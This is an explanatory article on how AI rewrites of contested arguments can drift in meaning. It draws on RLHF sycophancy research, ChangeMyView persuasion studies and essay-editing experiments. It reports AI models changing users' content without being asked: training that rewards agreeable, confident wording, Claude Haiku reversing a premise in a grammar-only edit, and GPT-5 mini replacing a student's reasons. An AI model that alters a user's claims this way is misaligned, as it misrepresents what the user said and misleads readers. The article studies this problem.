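# Risks when AI systems paraphrase contested arguments to make them more persuasive

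## What a rewrite can change in an argument

An AI rewrite of an argument is a version of someone's text that a language model produces, either at a person's request or through a feature of an online platform. People want rewrites when a draft is clumsy, too long, too sharp or unconvincing. The worry is that the model will change the argument while improving the prose. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports that over a billion people use language models, most commonly for help with writing, so even small changes to arguments could add up across a public debate.

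*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) opens with an imagined case. Someone drafts a post that reads "AI might be a useful tool for personalizing the education of students" and clicks a button labelled "Improve my post". The model returns "Let's embrace the potential of AI to personalize learning" and promises a revolution for every student. The writer finds this more engaging and publishes it. The rewrite has turned a remark that a tool might be useful into a call to adopt it. LinkedIn offered a similar post-improving feature for more than two years before withdrawing it.

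### Why models write what raters like

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next, and writes by repeating this prediction. Developers then train it further on the judgements of human raters, who pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. A second program, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the ones raters pick tend to score higher. The developer then adjusts the language model towards high scores while keeping it fairly close to its starting point. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out how this training affects any trait of a text. In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(βr) and rescales, where r is the answer's score and β measures how strongly training favours high scores. A trait becomes more common whenever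 answers with that trait tend to have larger multipliers. As an invented example, suppose raters choose the more confident of two wordings 55% of the time, and the model starts out using that wording half the time. The usual formula for turning choices into scores puts the confident wording 0.2 higher, and with β at 10 the trained model uses it about 88% of the time.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data of several widely used reward models. When only one of the two answers was laid out as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. The reward models overshot human preferences. In new tests on pairs that differed mainly in vagueness or mainly in jargon, they disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews earlier studies which found that agreement with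 the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of which answer people prefer. None of this work concerned rewriting, but someone who asks for help with an argument has usually shown the model what they believe, and it would be a little surprising if the same preferences did not affect the rewrite.

### The parts of an argument

In everyday speech an argument is often a quarrel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) uses a narrower sense: a structure in which some parts, the premises, support another part, the conclusion. Here is a two-sentence case, invented for illustration (whether its second sentence is true does not matter):

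> The state should probably raise its minimum wage a little. In most places that have tried a small rise, low-paid workers earned more and few of them lost their jobs.

The conclusion is that the state should raise its minimum wage a little, and the premise is the record of other places. The inference, or step from premise to conclusion, is that what went well in most other places will go well here. This step depends on assumptions the text doesn't state, for instance that this state resembles those places and that higher pay for many workers is worth a few lost jobs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* counts such implicit premises as part of the argument because the argument fails without them.

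Two other parts of an argument, scope and confidence, are easier to lose. Scope is the range of cases, times or people that a claim covers. The claim here covers small rises, low-paid workers, and most (not all) of the places that tried them. Confidence is how sure the author claims to be, and a hedge is a word that limits it, such as "probably" here. An argument's content is what it commits its author to, and consists of its conclusion, premises, inference, scope and confidence. Stance is the side a text takes and how strongly it does so. The stance here is mild support for a rise, and a reader can pick that up but forget all the reasons for it.

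An argument from past cases to a new one can make its conclusion likely but never certain, so "probably" is about as strong a claim as the premise supports. A rewrite that deletes "probably" makes the argument worse because the conclusion is then stronger than the premise supports.

A faithful rewrite changes an argument's wording but not its content. Tone, sentence order and the choice between near-synonyms are mostly separate from content. Logicians assessing an everyday argument start by removing such features, for example by cutting repetition and digression and turning rhetorical questions into plain statements.

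The line between the two is not sharp, though. The logician Gottlob Frege held that "dog" and "cur" contribute the same thought to a sentence and differ only in what he called colouring. Sander (2019), in *Two misconstruals of Frege's theory of colouring*, argues that colouring is more than private association, because shared usage fixes much of it. A speaker who says "but" instead of "and" hints, without asserting it, that what follows is unexpected. "Low-paid workers earned more, and a few lost their jobs" states the same facts as "low-paid workers earned more, but a few lost their jobs", but only the second prompts the reader to set the losses against the gains. Tone of voice can even reverse a sentence's meaning. The philosopher Michael Gilbert, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who angrily says "Fine, fine, you're right" without agreeing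 at all.

Making an angry text calmer can also remove a claim, because anger often expresses the judgement that something is outrageous. Suppose a tenant writes that the landlord left a family without heating for nine days in January and couldn't even be bothered to pick up the phone. A calm version keeps the nine days and the unanswered calls but loses the judgement that this was contemptible. If the tenant wanted readers to accept that judgement, the calm version has dropped a claim. A rough test is whether the author could state the tone as a sentence and would stand by it. The tenant would stand by "this is outrageous", but if someone writes in capitals out of habit, removing them loses no claim. The test is rough because people are often unsure how much they meant.

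### Four requests and one example

Polishing an argument means correcting its grammar and improving its flow and word choice. Softening it means making it more courteous or less confrontational. Simplifying it means shortening it or using easier words. Steelmanning means restating someone's argument in the strongest form the restater can find.

People who ask a model to polish, soften or simplify an argument generally expect its content to stay the same. People who ask for a steelman invite new content, and there is disagreement about whether the result still belongs to the original author. Meaning drift is a change of content that nobody asked for, so what counts as drift depends on the request. For example, adding a premise is drift if the model was asked to polish the argument, but not if it was asked to steelman it.

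The table shows four rewrites of the minimum-wage argument, also invented. Italics mark the words that change the content, and the last column lists every change, including omissions.

| Request | Rewritten version | Changes of content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Polish | *It is time for* the state to raise its minimum wage. *Places* that have tried a small rise saw low-paid workers earn more and *keep their jobs*. | "Probably" is gone, so confidence rises. "A little" is gone from the conclusion, which now covers a rise of any size. "Most places" has become all of them, and "few lost their jobs" has become none. "It is time" adds a claim about urgency. |
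| Soften | *Reasonable people disagree*, but the state *might consider* raising its minimum wage a little. In *some* places that have tried a small rise, low-paid workers *seem to have* earned more and few of them lost their jobs. | A recommendation has become a suggestion to think about it. "Most" has become "some". The premise has a hedge it did not have. There is a new claim about the state of the debate. |
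| Simplify | Raise the minimum wage a little. *Workers earn more and keep their jobs.* | "Probably" is gone. So are the places that tried it, which turns a report of past cases into a general law and changes the inference. "Low-paid" and "small rise" are gone from the premise, and "few" has become none. |
| Steelman | The state should probably raise its minimum wage a little. In most places that have tried a small rise, low-paid workers earned more and few of them lost their jobs, *and this state's economy is much like theirs*. *The gain to the many outweighs the loss to the few, whom the state can compensate.* | Two premises that the original arguably took for granted are now explicit. The claim about compensation is new, and it commits the author to a policy the original never mentioned. |

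Every change in the polished version makes the case for a rise bolder, and none was needed to correct the grammar. The softened version could have kept the original claims and been just as courteous by adding a friendly opening line.

No model wrote these versions, so they don't show how often such changes happen. Abdulhai and colleagues give an example of a real edit. A student had written that the perks of self-driving cars do not outweigh the cons, and so "perhaps America is not ready". Asked to edit the paragraph for grammar, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America is not ready. It also dropped "perhaps" and added that the country must wait until it can introduce the cars efficiently. The new premise is roughly the opposite of the student's and does not support the conclusion.

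### Four checks for a faithful rewrite

The changes in the table suggest four ways of testing a rewrite, each of which catches things the others let through.

One test of a faithful rewrite is that *each version entails the other*, so that if everything in one is true, everything in the other must be true too. A checker who asks only whether the new text implies the old one will miss overstatements. For example, "no workers lost their jobs" implies "no more than a few workers lost their jobs", but it is a stronger claim. Software can approximate this comparison, with limits that the evidence on before-and-after edits shows. Even when both versions entail each other, the rewrite may have lost the inference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that asserting that one proposition implies another is not the same as offering the first as a reason for the second. Likewise, a rewrite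 could keep both minimum-wage claims but present them as unrelated remarks, which would pass the test but remove the argument. The test also misses differences in connotation, such as that between "dog" and "cur", and it is too strict for summaries, because a short text rarely entails everything in a long one.

One test of a faithful rewrite is whether the author would sign it. The author is the one person who knows what the text meant, and can notice if the rewrite has lost a tone that mattered. But people sign things for other reasons. The writer in the example from Tsirtsis and colleagues accepts the new post because it is more engaging, and might on reflection even come to hold the bolder view. The signature then shows that the writer likes the new argument, not that it matches the old one. An author may also reject a faithful version because it sounds like someone else. And when the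 rewrite restates the argument of an opponent or a long-dead writer, there may be nobody to ask.

*An objection to the original still applies.* Suppose a critic of the minimum-wage argument says that the places in question were all enjoying a boom. That objection no longer applies to the simplified version, which doesn't mention the places. If the critic asks about the few who lost their jobs, the steelmanned version already includes an answer. But the check misses the change in the polished version, because every old objection still applies to it, along with some new ones. For example, one town where a small rise eliminated a single job would refute the polished premise but not the original. Also checking whether objections to the new version apply to the original fixes much of this problem, though the result still depends on which objections the checker thinks of.

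*A reader would guess the same stance and confidence.* In this test, different readers see the two versions and say which side the author takes and how sure the author is. The softened and polished versions would probably both fail. The test requires no logical analysis or access to the author, but it doesn't show whether the reasons have changed. If a rewrite replaced the record of other places with the claim that neighbouring states already pay more, readers might still report the same mild support for a rise. Readers also bring their own views to a disputed question, so a small shift may be visible only in the average of many readers' answers.

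### Persuading by reasons and by other means

A text can pass all four checks and still move readers differently from the original. A writer persuades by giving reasons when readers weigh the premises and change their minds because of how well those premises support the conclusion. Some philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy call this "convincing" and use "persuading" for rhetorical influence that may be manipulative. Writers can also influence readers through flattery, pressure, exaggeration or word choice. The encyclopedia's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that it has a 90% survival rate than when they hear that it has a 10% fatality rate, though each description entails the other. A rewriter who changes "few of them lost their jobs" to "nearly all of them kept their jobs"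 makes the same kind of switch.

Not every appeal to feeling is clearly manipulative. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, for example, may not be, even for viewers who already know the facts. The philosopher Robert Noggle proposes that manipulating someone means trying to make them feel an emotion that does not fit the situation. On that view, it may be fine to pass the tenant's anger on to a reader if nine days without heating in January warrants it.

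An argument's quality is separate from its persuasiveness. *The Concept of an Argument* treats persuasion as one use of arguments, noting that there are presumably arguments nobody will ever think of. A common standard in informal logic requires premises to be acceptable, relevant, and sufficient for the conclusion. Persuasiveness is an effect on an audience, and it can increase while the argument gets worse on all three criteria. The polished minimum-wage argument may well persuade more readers than the original, even though its premise is easier to refute and doesn't fully support its conclusion. Some logicians define fallacies as patterns of argument that persuade more than they prove.

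A rewrite can also make a text more persuasive legitimately, by clarifying a sound reason that was hard to see in a muddled draft. If researchers record only how many people changed their minds, they cannot distinguish this effect from that of removing a hedge.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy disputes the defense that deliberate framing is harmless because every wording influences the reader. It compares this to a crowded subway car, where passengers will inevitably bump into each other, but that does not entitle one of them to push a rival out of the door. The analogy fits a model's rewrite imperfectly, because most accounts of manipulation require someone who intends it. A writer who accepts a polished draft may not have intended to manipulate anyone, and the slant may come from the model's training on the preferences of raters who never saw the argument.

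## Observed debates: what goes with changed minds on ChangeMyView

People who ask a model to make an argument more persuasive rarely say what would count as success. One way to find an answer is to study debates where people changed their minds. Most online arguments are little help because people rarely say when the other side has convinced them, but the rules of ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, ask them to.

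### The forum and the delta

Kal Turnbull founded ChangeMyView at 17 because he had become obsessed with what leads people to change their minds (South Carolina Public Radio, 2017). A user posts an opinion with reasons, and other users, called challengers, argue against it. The poster must write at least 500 characters and be willing to reply within three hours. When a reply changes the poster's view, the poster answers it with the Greek letter delta (Δ) and explains what changed.

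Petruzzellis, Bonchi and colleagues, in *On the Relation between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit*, point out that posters also award deltas for partial changes of mind. They found some evidence that deltas reflect more than politeness. Posters who had awarded one were more likely to join or leave certain political communities on Reddit afterwards, and were roughly 20% more likely to leave a pro-Trump forum.

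The comment that receives a delta is not always what changed the poster's mind. Jo, Poddar and colleagues (2018), in *Attentive Interaction Model*, describe how a poster can read a comment without being persuaded, talk to other people, and then come back and give it a delta. A delta also records only that something persuaded the poster, so a false claim can earn one as easily as a true one.

### Pairs of similar replies

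Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016), in *Winning Arguments*, collected the forum's discussions from January 2013 to the end of August 2015. They used 18,363 discussions to look for patterns and kept 2,263 later ones for testing. Even on this forum, about 70% of the discussions with at least ten replies from challengers and one from the poster ended without the poster awarding a delta for a changed view.

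Some factors associated with winning a delta had nothing to do with wording. In busy discussions, the first two challengers to reply were three times as likely to win one as the tenth. Challengers who were still arguing with the poster after five rounds had almost no chance. To study wording, Tan and colleagues needed to compare replies that differed in little else.

They therefore paired each challenger who won a delta with the one in the same discussion who had not and whose opening reply used the most similar vocabulary. They measured similarity with the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of different words two texts share divided by the number of different words in the two texts together, leaving out function words such as "the" and "of". If two replies each have 60 different content words and share 20 of them, the coefficient is 20/100, or 0.2. Both replies in a pair answer the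 same person about the same opinion, and they usually make related claims. This gave 3,456 pairs for finding patterns and 807 for testing them.

In one pair, the poster thought drivers should choose their own speed as long as they weren't reckless. One challenger asked who would decide what counts as reckless, and how courts and insurers would assign blame for a crash. The other, who won the delta, described driving at the limit of 65 miles per hour and coming up on someone doing 40, with barely time to react.

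Across the pairs, winning replies tended to be longer. Relative to their length, they shared fewer content words with the original post but more function words. They also used calmer language and more links, hedges, examples, paragraphs and bulleted lists.

Tan and colleagues then tested how well they could use such features to predict the winner of an unseen pair, where guessing would be right half the time. Predictions from features that compare the reply with the post were right 65.1% of the time. Predictions from a "bag of words", which records only how often each word occurs in the reply, were right 59.6% of the time, and word count alone did about as well. Comparing the reply with the post therefore helps predict the winner, but the predictions were still wrong for about a third of pairs.

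### Taking length out

A longer reply contains more of nearly everything, so if winning replies have more hedges, that may be only because they have more words. Tan and colleagues checked this by cutting the longer reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one. Word count could then no longer predict which reply won, but the features comparing reply and post did almost as well as before.

The table sorts the main features by what happened after this truncation and by whether a rewriter could produce them without changing the content. The last column is a judgement based on the earlier account of content, not a finding of the study.

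| Feature of winning replies | After truncation | Possible without changing the content? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer content words shared with the post | Still present | Sometimes, through synonyms. New points have the same effect. |
| More links | Still present | Only if the draft already relies on the linked source. |
| Calmer words | Still present | Often, unless the anger was itself a claim. |
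| More function words shared with the post | Opposite direction | Yes. |
| More hedges | No clear difference | No. A hedge sets the author's confidence. |
| More phrases such as "for example" | No clear difference | Only if the draft already has the examples. |
| More words | Equal by design | Yes, by padding or by spelling out what is there. |
| More paragraphs, lists and italics | Impossible to test | Yes. |

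Hedges show why the truncation check matters. Persuasive replies contained more of them at full length, which could suggest that modest language persuades, but the difference disappears after truncation. Even at full length, the share of a reply's words that are hedges was not among the features that passed the significance test. Hedges may still matter, because truncation removes the ends of long replies, where challengers may do their hedging.

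Other work on the same discussions is inconclusive. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, controlled for length and found that replies with more words like "certainly" and "nothing" were slightly more likely to win deltas. But Jo and colleagues found that "can" and "can be" were associated with winning deltas, and "should" and "no" with not winning them. This evidence doesn't justify adding or deleting a writer's "probably".

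The result about calm language may also reflect what replies were about, not only their tone. Tan and colleagues scored each reply by averaging its content words' ratings from a list of how exciting or calming individual words are. The list rates "terrorism" as exciting and "librarian" as calm. Replacing "idiotic" with "mistaken" would probably make a reply calmer on this measure, but so would replacing an example about bombings with one about library budgets. Pairing replies by vocabulary reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Experiments can test more directly whether courteous rewording persuades anyone.

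### New points or just new words

The most predictive feature in the study was the difference in content words between reply and post. These words carry the subject matter, even though Tan and colleagues had chosen their pairs to play down what challengers said and bring out how they said it. But a reply can use different words without making different points. Suppose a reply has 40 different content words and 10 of them also occur in the post, an overlap of 25%. A rewriter can lower the overlap to 20% either by swapping two of the shared words for synonyms or by adding an example with ten new content words.

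Some evidence suggests that new points matter, not just new vocabulary. Tan and colleagues also tried measures of distance based on word embeddings, which represent words as positions in space so that words with related meanings lie close together. Swapping a word for a synonym hardly changes such a distance. These measures predicted deltas on their own but added nothing once the model included the word-overlap features.

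Jo and colleagues read a sample of discussions and came to a similar view. Challengers often corrected details in the poster's reasoning, but this often failed even when the correction was right. Successful replies tended to fill a gap in the reasoning or offer another way of looking at the issue. In one discussion, a poster dismissed DNA tests as worthless, partly because a test had reported that the poster's mother was a quarter black when none of her grandparents were. One challenger explained why knowing the grandparents didn't rule this out, but didn't persuade the poster. Another earned a delta with a reply that explained what such tests probably analyse and how copying errors in DNA can affect it, and said that the tests have limits but aren't worthless.

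Chen and colleagues provide a check on these findings, using 3,016 pairs of replies from the same collection but choosing the losing reply at random instead of by similarity. After controlling for length, they found an odds ratio of 1.15 for using different content words from the post and 1.16 for including a link. An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two situations, where the odds are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. These effects are small but in the same direction as the earlier ones. *Characteristics of persuasive deltaboard members*, which compared the forum's top persuaders with equally active users, similarly found that the top persuaders cited outside evidence more often and wrote longer comments.

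None of these researchers studied rewriting, so applying their findings to a rewriter is an inference. If a developer tuned a model to win deltas, the tuning would push the model to add to or replace the content of the drafts it received. Most changes that leave content alone, such as adding lists or matching the poster's function words, have weak support once length is controlled for. The features with better support are mostly new points and sources. For example, a faithful rewriter could turn the questions in the losing reply about speed limits into statements and tidy the grammar. To give the reply what the winning one had, the rewriter would have to insert the scene on the highway. That might well persuade more people, but it would change the argument by adding a premise its author never offered.

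The inference has limits. A rewriter could sometimes make a draft more persuasive without changing its content, by bringing out a good point that was hard to find. The pressure to change content also exists only if someone rewards the model for changing minds, and developers who train on raters' preferences are rewarding something else.

A model that revises replies according to its own judgements of persuasiveness might even err in the opposite direction, by leaving out the new material that people respond to. Chen and colleagues showed individual replies to eight models and asked them to judge, as the original poster, whether each reply had changed their view. They measured agreement with the real outcomes by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.18, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest. The models tended to favour replies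 whose content words were closer to the original post, whereas the human posters tended to favour replies that were further from it.

### Signals of knowledge, similarity and trust

*The language of opinion change on social media* (Monti, Aiello and colleagues, 2022) examined social dimensions, meaning the social purposes that language can serve, which word counts capture only in part. These include conveying knowledge, expressing trust, pointing out similarity, giving support, conferring status and voicing conflict. The study covered 46,046 posts on social and political questions from the forum, with about 3.7 million comments. Software trained on about 9,000 hand-labelled sentences scored every comment on each dimension. A comment counted as expressing a dimension if its score was in roughly the top 15%, with an adjustment for length.

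The odds of conveying knowledge were 119% higher for comments that won a delta than for those that didn't. The odds were 80% higher for similarity and 65% higher for trust. If 10% of the comments without a delta conveyed knowledge, for example, 119% higher odds would mean that about 20% of the winning comments did. In the regressions, status was negatively associated with winning a delta, perhaps because people praise a post when they agree with it.

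These differences are of little help in predicting whether any one comment will win a delta. Only about 1% of the comments won one, so doubling the odds would still leave nearly all of them without one. When Monti and colleagues put the dimensions into a single regression, the odds ratio for knowledge fell to 1.22, and the model explained about 2% of the variation by the measure they used.

Two of their examples show why a rewriter can't simply add signals of similarity to a text. The software treats "I'm glad to know we agree on this" and "My friends used to live in a large city in Asia too" as the same kind of signal. But a model that added the sentence about Asia to someone's draft would be inventing a fact about their life, and even the first sentence would commit the author to agreeing.

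Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, used the same software to test whether models' replies resemble the human replies that change minds. They had three models (Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and a small version of Llama 2) write a counter-argument to each of 13,504 social and political posts from the forum. They gave the model the post and told it that it had one chance to change the poster's view. For each dimension, they divided the odds of finding it in a model's reply by the odds of finding it in a human reply that had won a delta, so a ratio above 1 meant that the models used the dimension more.

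Nearly every model reply expressed trust, often by opening with "I understand your perspective", but trust was the second rarest dimension in the human replies that won deltas. The models also offered far more support than those human replies did. The two dimensions most strongly associated with deltas were knowledge and similarity, and the odds of finding them were 47% and 39% lower, respectively, in the model replies than in the winning human ones.

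The models' frequent use of trust phrases doesn't mean they had learned what changes minds. Monti and colleagues note that their software can't distinguish "you trust me" from "I trust you". One of their examples of trust from a successful comment is "I believe what they're saying", which expresses a judgment about whether someone is reliable. "I understand your perspective" is closer to a courtesy that could open a reply to anyone.

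Even so, raters preferred the model's replies in a study by Dönmez and Falenska, which used 100 sets, each containing an original post, a human comment that had won a delta and a reply by GPT-3.5-turbo. Without being told which reply was which, three raters per set chose the one they thought more likely to change the poster's view. The majority picked the model's reply in 83% of the sets. In the 58 sets where the raters agreed with both replies or with neither, they still preferred the model's in 49, so agreement alone doesn't explain the preference.

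The result is striking because the human comments had already succeeded, according to the forum's records. The models' replies might have succeeded more often, but no poster saw them. The raters were bystanders guessing about a stranger, and such guesses may be unreliable. In a small trial by Tan and colleagues, people did no better than chance at telling which of two posters would change their mind. The comparison may also have been unfair to the human comments. When a poster awarded a delta late in a conversation, the researchers counted all of that challenger's earlier comments in the exchange as successful, so some raters may have compared a fragment of a conversation with a complete essay.

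The models, GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 2, are also several generations behind those people use in late 2026, which may open their replies differently and know much more. All three models wrote their replies from scratch, whereas a model given a human draft full of evidence might keep the evidence and only add the courtesies. The experiment does suggest that pleasing bystanders and changing a poster's mind can require different texts. This matters because developers train models on the preferences of people who are more like the bystanders.

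### Does it help to concede a point?

Unlike "I understand your perspective", which commits a writer to almost nothing, a concession such as "you're right that small rises do little harm" commits the challenger to a new claim. If a model adds such a concession to a draft while making it more persuasive, it has changed the content.

In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) analyzed 3,051 posts and about 293,000 comments from Tan and colleagues' collection. They used language models to classify replies by ten strategies, then fitted a statistical model of which replies won deltas. Conceding and compromising had the largest positive coefficient, 0.86, followed by building empathy and rapport at 0.39. Logical reasoning and evidence was slightly negative at −0.16, while challenging the poster's assumptions was at −0.37 and deflecting attention at −0.48. Because the statistical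 model also lets each strategy's effect vary with a language model's forecast for the discussion, the coefficients are better for ranking the strategies than for measuring the size of their effects.

The negative figure for reasoning and evidence may conflict less than it seems to with the findings on links and knowledge. Freeborn and colleagues warn that their category may include replies that mention evidence without using it well. Logical reasoning was also the most common strategy, so it includes many bad arguments as well as good ones.

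*ChangeMyView Through Concessions* (2018) conflicts more directly with the finding on concessions. It compared winning and losing comments that people had labelled by hand. In two of its three samples, concessions were about as common in both, and in the third they were less common in the winning comments. The results may differ partly because Freeborn and colleagues used a broader category, which includes offering compromises and finding common ground, and partly because a language model did most of their labelling. Causation may also run in the other direction, with challengers offering compromises because the poster has already started to give way.

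Freeborn and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change that a delta can stand for: a full reversal, in which the poster abandons the original view; a modification, in which the poster qualifies it; and a concession, in which the poster grants a good point without changing their mind. For example, someone who opposes any rise in the minimum wage might come to support one, come to oppose only large rises, or admit that few workers lose their jobs but still oppose all rises. But the researchers draw this distinction only in their discussion of concepts. Their results, like those of the other studies, don't separate the three kinds, so we can't tell from the published coefficients whether challengers who concede a point are winning real converts or getting a polite concession in return.

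### Who takes part, and how they behave

All these findings are correlations, and Tan and colleagues say they don't claim any causal explanation. Monti and colleagues go somewhat further, arguing that a poster's choices can't bias the comparison because the poster has no control over who replies. That is a fair point about posters, but challengers choose what to write and which posts to answer. Tan and colleagues found that challengers who had made many attempts succeeded more often, yet among people with at least 16 attempts, the success rate didn't rise over time. One explanation is that some people were more persuasive from the start. If those people also happen to cite sources, links will correlate with deltas even if adding a link to somebody else's reply would do nothing.

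The posters are also unusual, because the forum requires them to accept that they may be wrong or to want help changing their view. Petruzzellis and colleagues compared ChangeMyView users with similarly active users of a general question-and-answer forum on Reddit, and found that the ChangeMyView users had about 50% higher odds of later moving between political communities. Most arguments that people ask a model to improve will reach readers who never invited anyone to change their minds. Those readers may respond differently to new evidence, and they may stop reading a long reply that a ChangeMyView poster, who has promised to engage, would finish.

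The forum's norms of politeness affect the results in ways that are hard to separate. Moderators enforce rules on how people argue, so the most hostile replies may be rare or missing from the data, and researchers can't use it to measure how much rudeness reduces persuasion. The same norms may lead posters to reward a friendly challenger partly out of gratitude, which would make empathy and concession look more persuasive than they are. Testing whether the wording itself makes the difference requires varying it while holding the rest fixed, or at least assigning replies to posters at random. Researchers at the University of Zurich later ran an experiment with AI-written replies on ChangeMyView without telling its users.

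## Before-and-after comparisons: edits that were told to keep the meaning

The ChangeMyView studies compared replies by different people, so they can't show how a model changes one person's argument. To study that, researchers need the same text before and after a rewrite, and a way to measure how much its content changed. Every available measure misses some changes, which is the source of most doubts about the findings below.

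### Measuring meaning drift

Claude Haiku's grammar edit of the paragraph on self-driving cars is a good test case for any measure of drift. It changed "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The student's sentence means the benefits are at most as large as the drawbacks, while the edited one means they are at least as large, so both can be true only if the two are equal. The model replaced "perks" and "cons" with more formal words and, probably by accident, reversed their order. It also added a claim, absent from the student's paragraph, that the tension of the changeover would last until production costs fall.

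Embedding distance would hardly detect the reversal. An embedding model gives each text a position in space, and researchers measure drift as the distance between the draft and the rewrite. Swapping "benefits" and "drawbacks" leaves the topic and nearly all the words unchanged, so the text's position barely moves. Turning a chatty paragraph into formal prose can move it much further, even if every claim stays the same.

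The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a cruder measure that compares only how often each word appears. It averages each word's share of the two texts, then calculates how far each text departs from those averages. It is zero when both texts use the same words in the same proportions, and reaches its maximum when they have no words in common. It does not distinguish replacing a word with a synonym from adding a new claim, and it would be zero if a rewriter only moved the word "not" from one sentence to another.

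A stance classifier is a program that estimates which side a text takes, often as a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). It would probably put both versions of the self-driving paragraph on the same side, because both conclude that America isn't ready. Developers build these classifiers from example texts, so the score can reflect any difference between the two sides' examples. If supporters in the examples tend to write cheerfully, a more cheerful rewrite will score as more favourable.

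Of the available measures, an entailment model has the best chance of catching the reversed premise. It takes two passages and estimates whether the first makes the second true, contradicts it or leaves it open. Running it in both directions automates the check that each version entails the other. With a long argument, though, someone has to decide which sentences to compare. Changes in style can also mislead the model. If an edit turns "Who would trust a computer with their children?" into "People would not trust a computer with their children", the point is arguably the same, but a question doesn't strictly entail anything, so the software may report a change. Neither of the two main research teams discussed below used an entailment model.

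Researchers can also use a language model as a judge. This is flexible because they can ask the question in ordinary words, but the answer may depend on the wording, and the judge may have the same tendencies as the model that did the rewriting. The judge could easily rate a text as neutral because it is polite, for instance when the writer grants that both sides have a point before firmly choosing one.

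People can check this software's work, but they disagree about which edits change the meaning and which change only the style. Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, had a model reword claims from scientific papers while preserving their meaning. Four language-technology researchers checked 282 rewrites and judged 81.8% of them consistent with the original. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.25, partly because they called most rewrites consistent, which makes agreement by chance likely. A statistic less sensitive to this was 0.71. The checkers agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon, but not about which rewrites contained one. The share of consistent rewrites was lowest, at 74.5%, when the prompt asked for text that would impress peer reviewers, and highest, at 90%, when the model only inserted one decorative word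 such as "noteworthy".

### Student essays revised by people and by models

Abdulhai and colleagues studied 86 essays for or against self-driving cars, written by university students in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their draft after an expert commented on it, which provided a human revision for comparison. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and asked for five types of edit: a general revision, a "minimal" edit, a grammar correction, a completion of the essay and an expansion of its ideas.

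They converted every version into an embedding and projected the embeddings onto the two dimensions along which the texts differ most. The students' own revisions moved short distances in many directions, while the models' revisions moved further and mostly in the same direction, into an area with no human essays. GPT-5 mini moved the essays furthest and Claude Haiku the least. Word counts showed a similar pattern. The divergence between draft and revision was mostly between 0.2 and 0.3 for the students, but it averaged 0.476 for general revisions by Claude Haiku and was above 0.7 for many of those by GPT-5 mini.

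Abdulhai and colleagues interpret the shared direction as a move towards supporting self-driving cars, based on examples they read. The map can't show this by itself, because the essays could also have moved in parallel if the models had only made the students' prose more formal. The models did make it more formal. In general revisions, they cut pronouns by 40–60% and increased adjectives by 57–90%, whereas the students typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. The researchers found the same pattern with a second embedding model, so a quirk of the first is an unlikely explanation, but both embedding models may be sensitive to formality.

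The prompts are a bigger problem for the claim that even light edits distort meaning. The prompt for "minimal" edits was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which sets no limit on how much the model may change. Only the grammar prompt asked for edits that should leave the content alone. With one of the embedding models, grammar edits moved the essays by about 0.04 to 0.05, while "minimal" edits moved them by 0.22 to 0.35, about as far as expansions did.

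The expert's comments also affected the results. They covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so following them could require changing content even when the prompt mentioned only grammar. With the other embedding model, grammar edits moved the essays by 0.010 to 0.013 without the comments, compared with 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini with them. By this measure, a writer who asks only for grammar corrections gets a fairly small shift, but the measure would barely detect a reversed premise.

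Reading the essays reveals changes that can't be seen in the distances. One student describes a car crash that seriously injured a roommate's friends. After weighing both sides, the student says they would not buy a self-driving car because they find driving calming and enjoyable. GPT-5 mini's grammar edit kept both the refusal and the reason. But it changed the student's "one point" in favour of self-driving cars to "one strong argument", and it used "if" to make the student's statement that the cars would be electric conditional.

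Its general revision changed much more. It blamed the crash partly on impaired judgment, which the student never said about these friends, and it left out the pleasure of driving. The writer still won't buy a self-driving car, but now because technical, legal and educational gaps remain, and the essay supports continued development of the technology. A critic could answer the new essay by showing that engineers and lawmakers had closed those gaps, but that wouldn't answer the original, whose author likes to drive.

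The student's own revision of this essay also changed the content a great deal, adding a thesis against popularising self-driving cars and new points about lost jobs and inattentive passengers. Authors are free to change their own arguments, so this isn't drift. But it makes the human baseline a poor fit for judging grammar edits, because the baseline depends on how much students rethought their essays after an expert's comments. A copy-editor correcting a stranger's essay would be closer to what people ask of a model.

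### Letting the model write

In a second study, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, to use as they liked. GPT-4o then labelled each essay as for, against or neutral. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users of GPT-4o mini than in the control group. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the control group's essays had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been.

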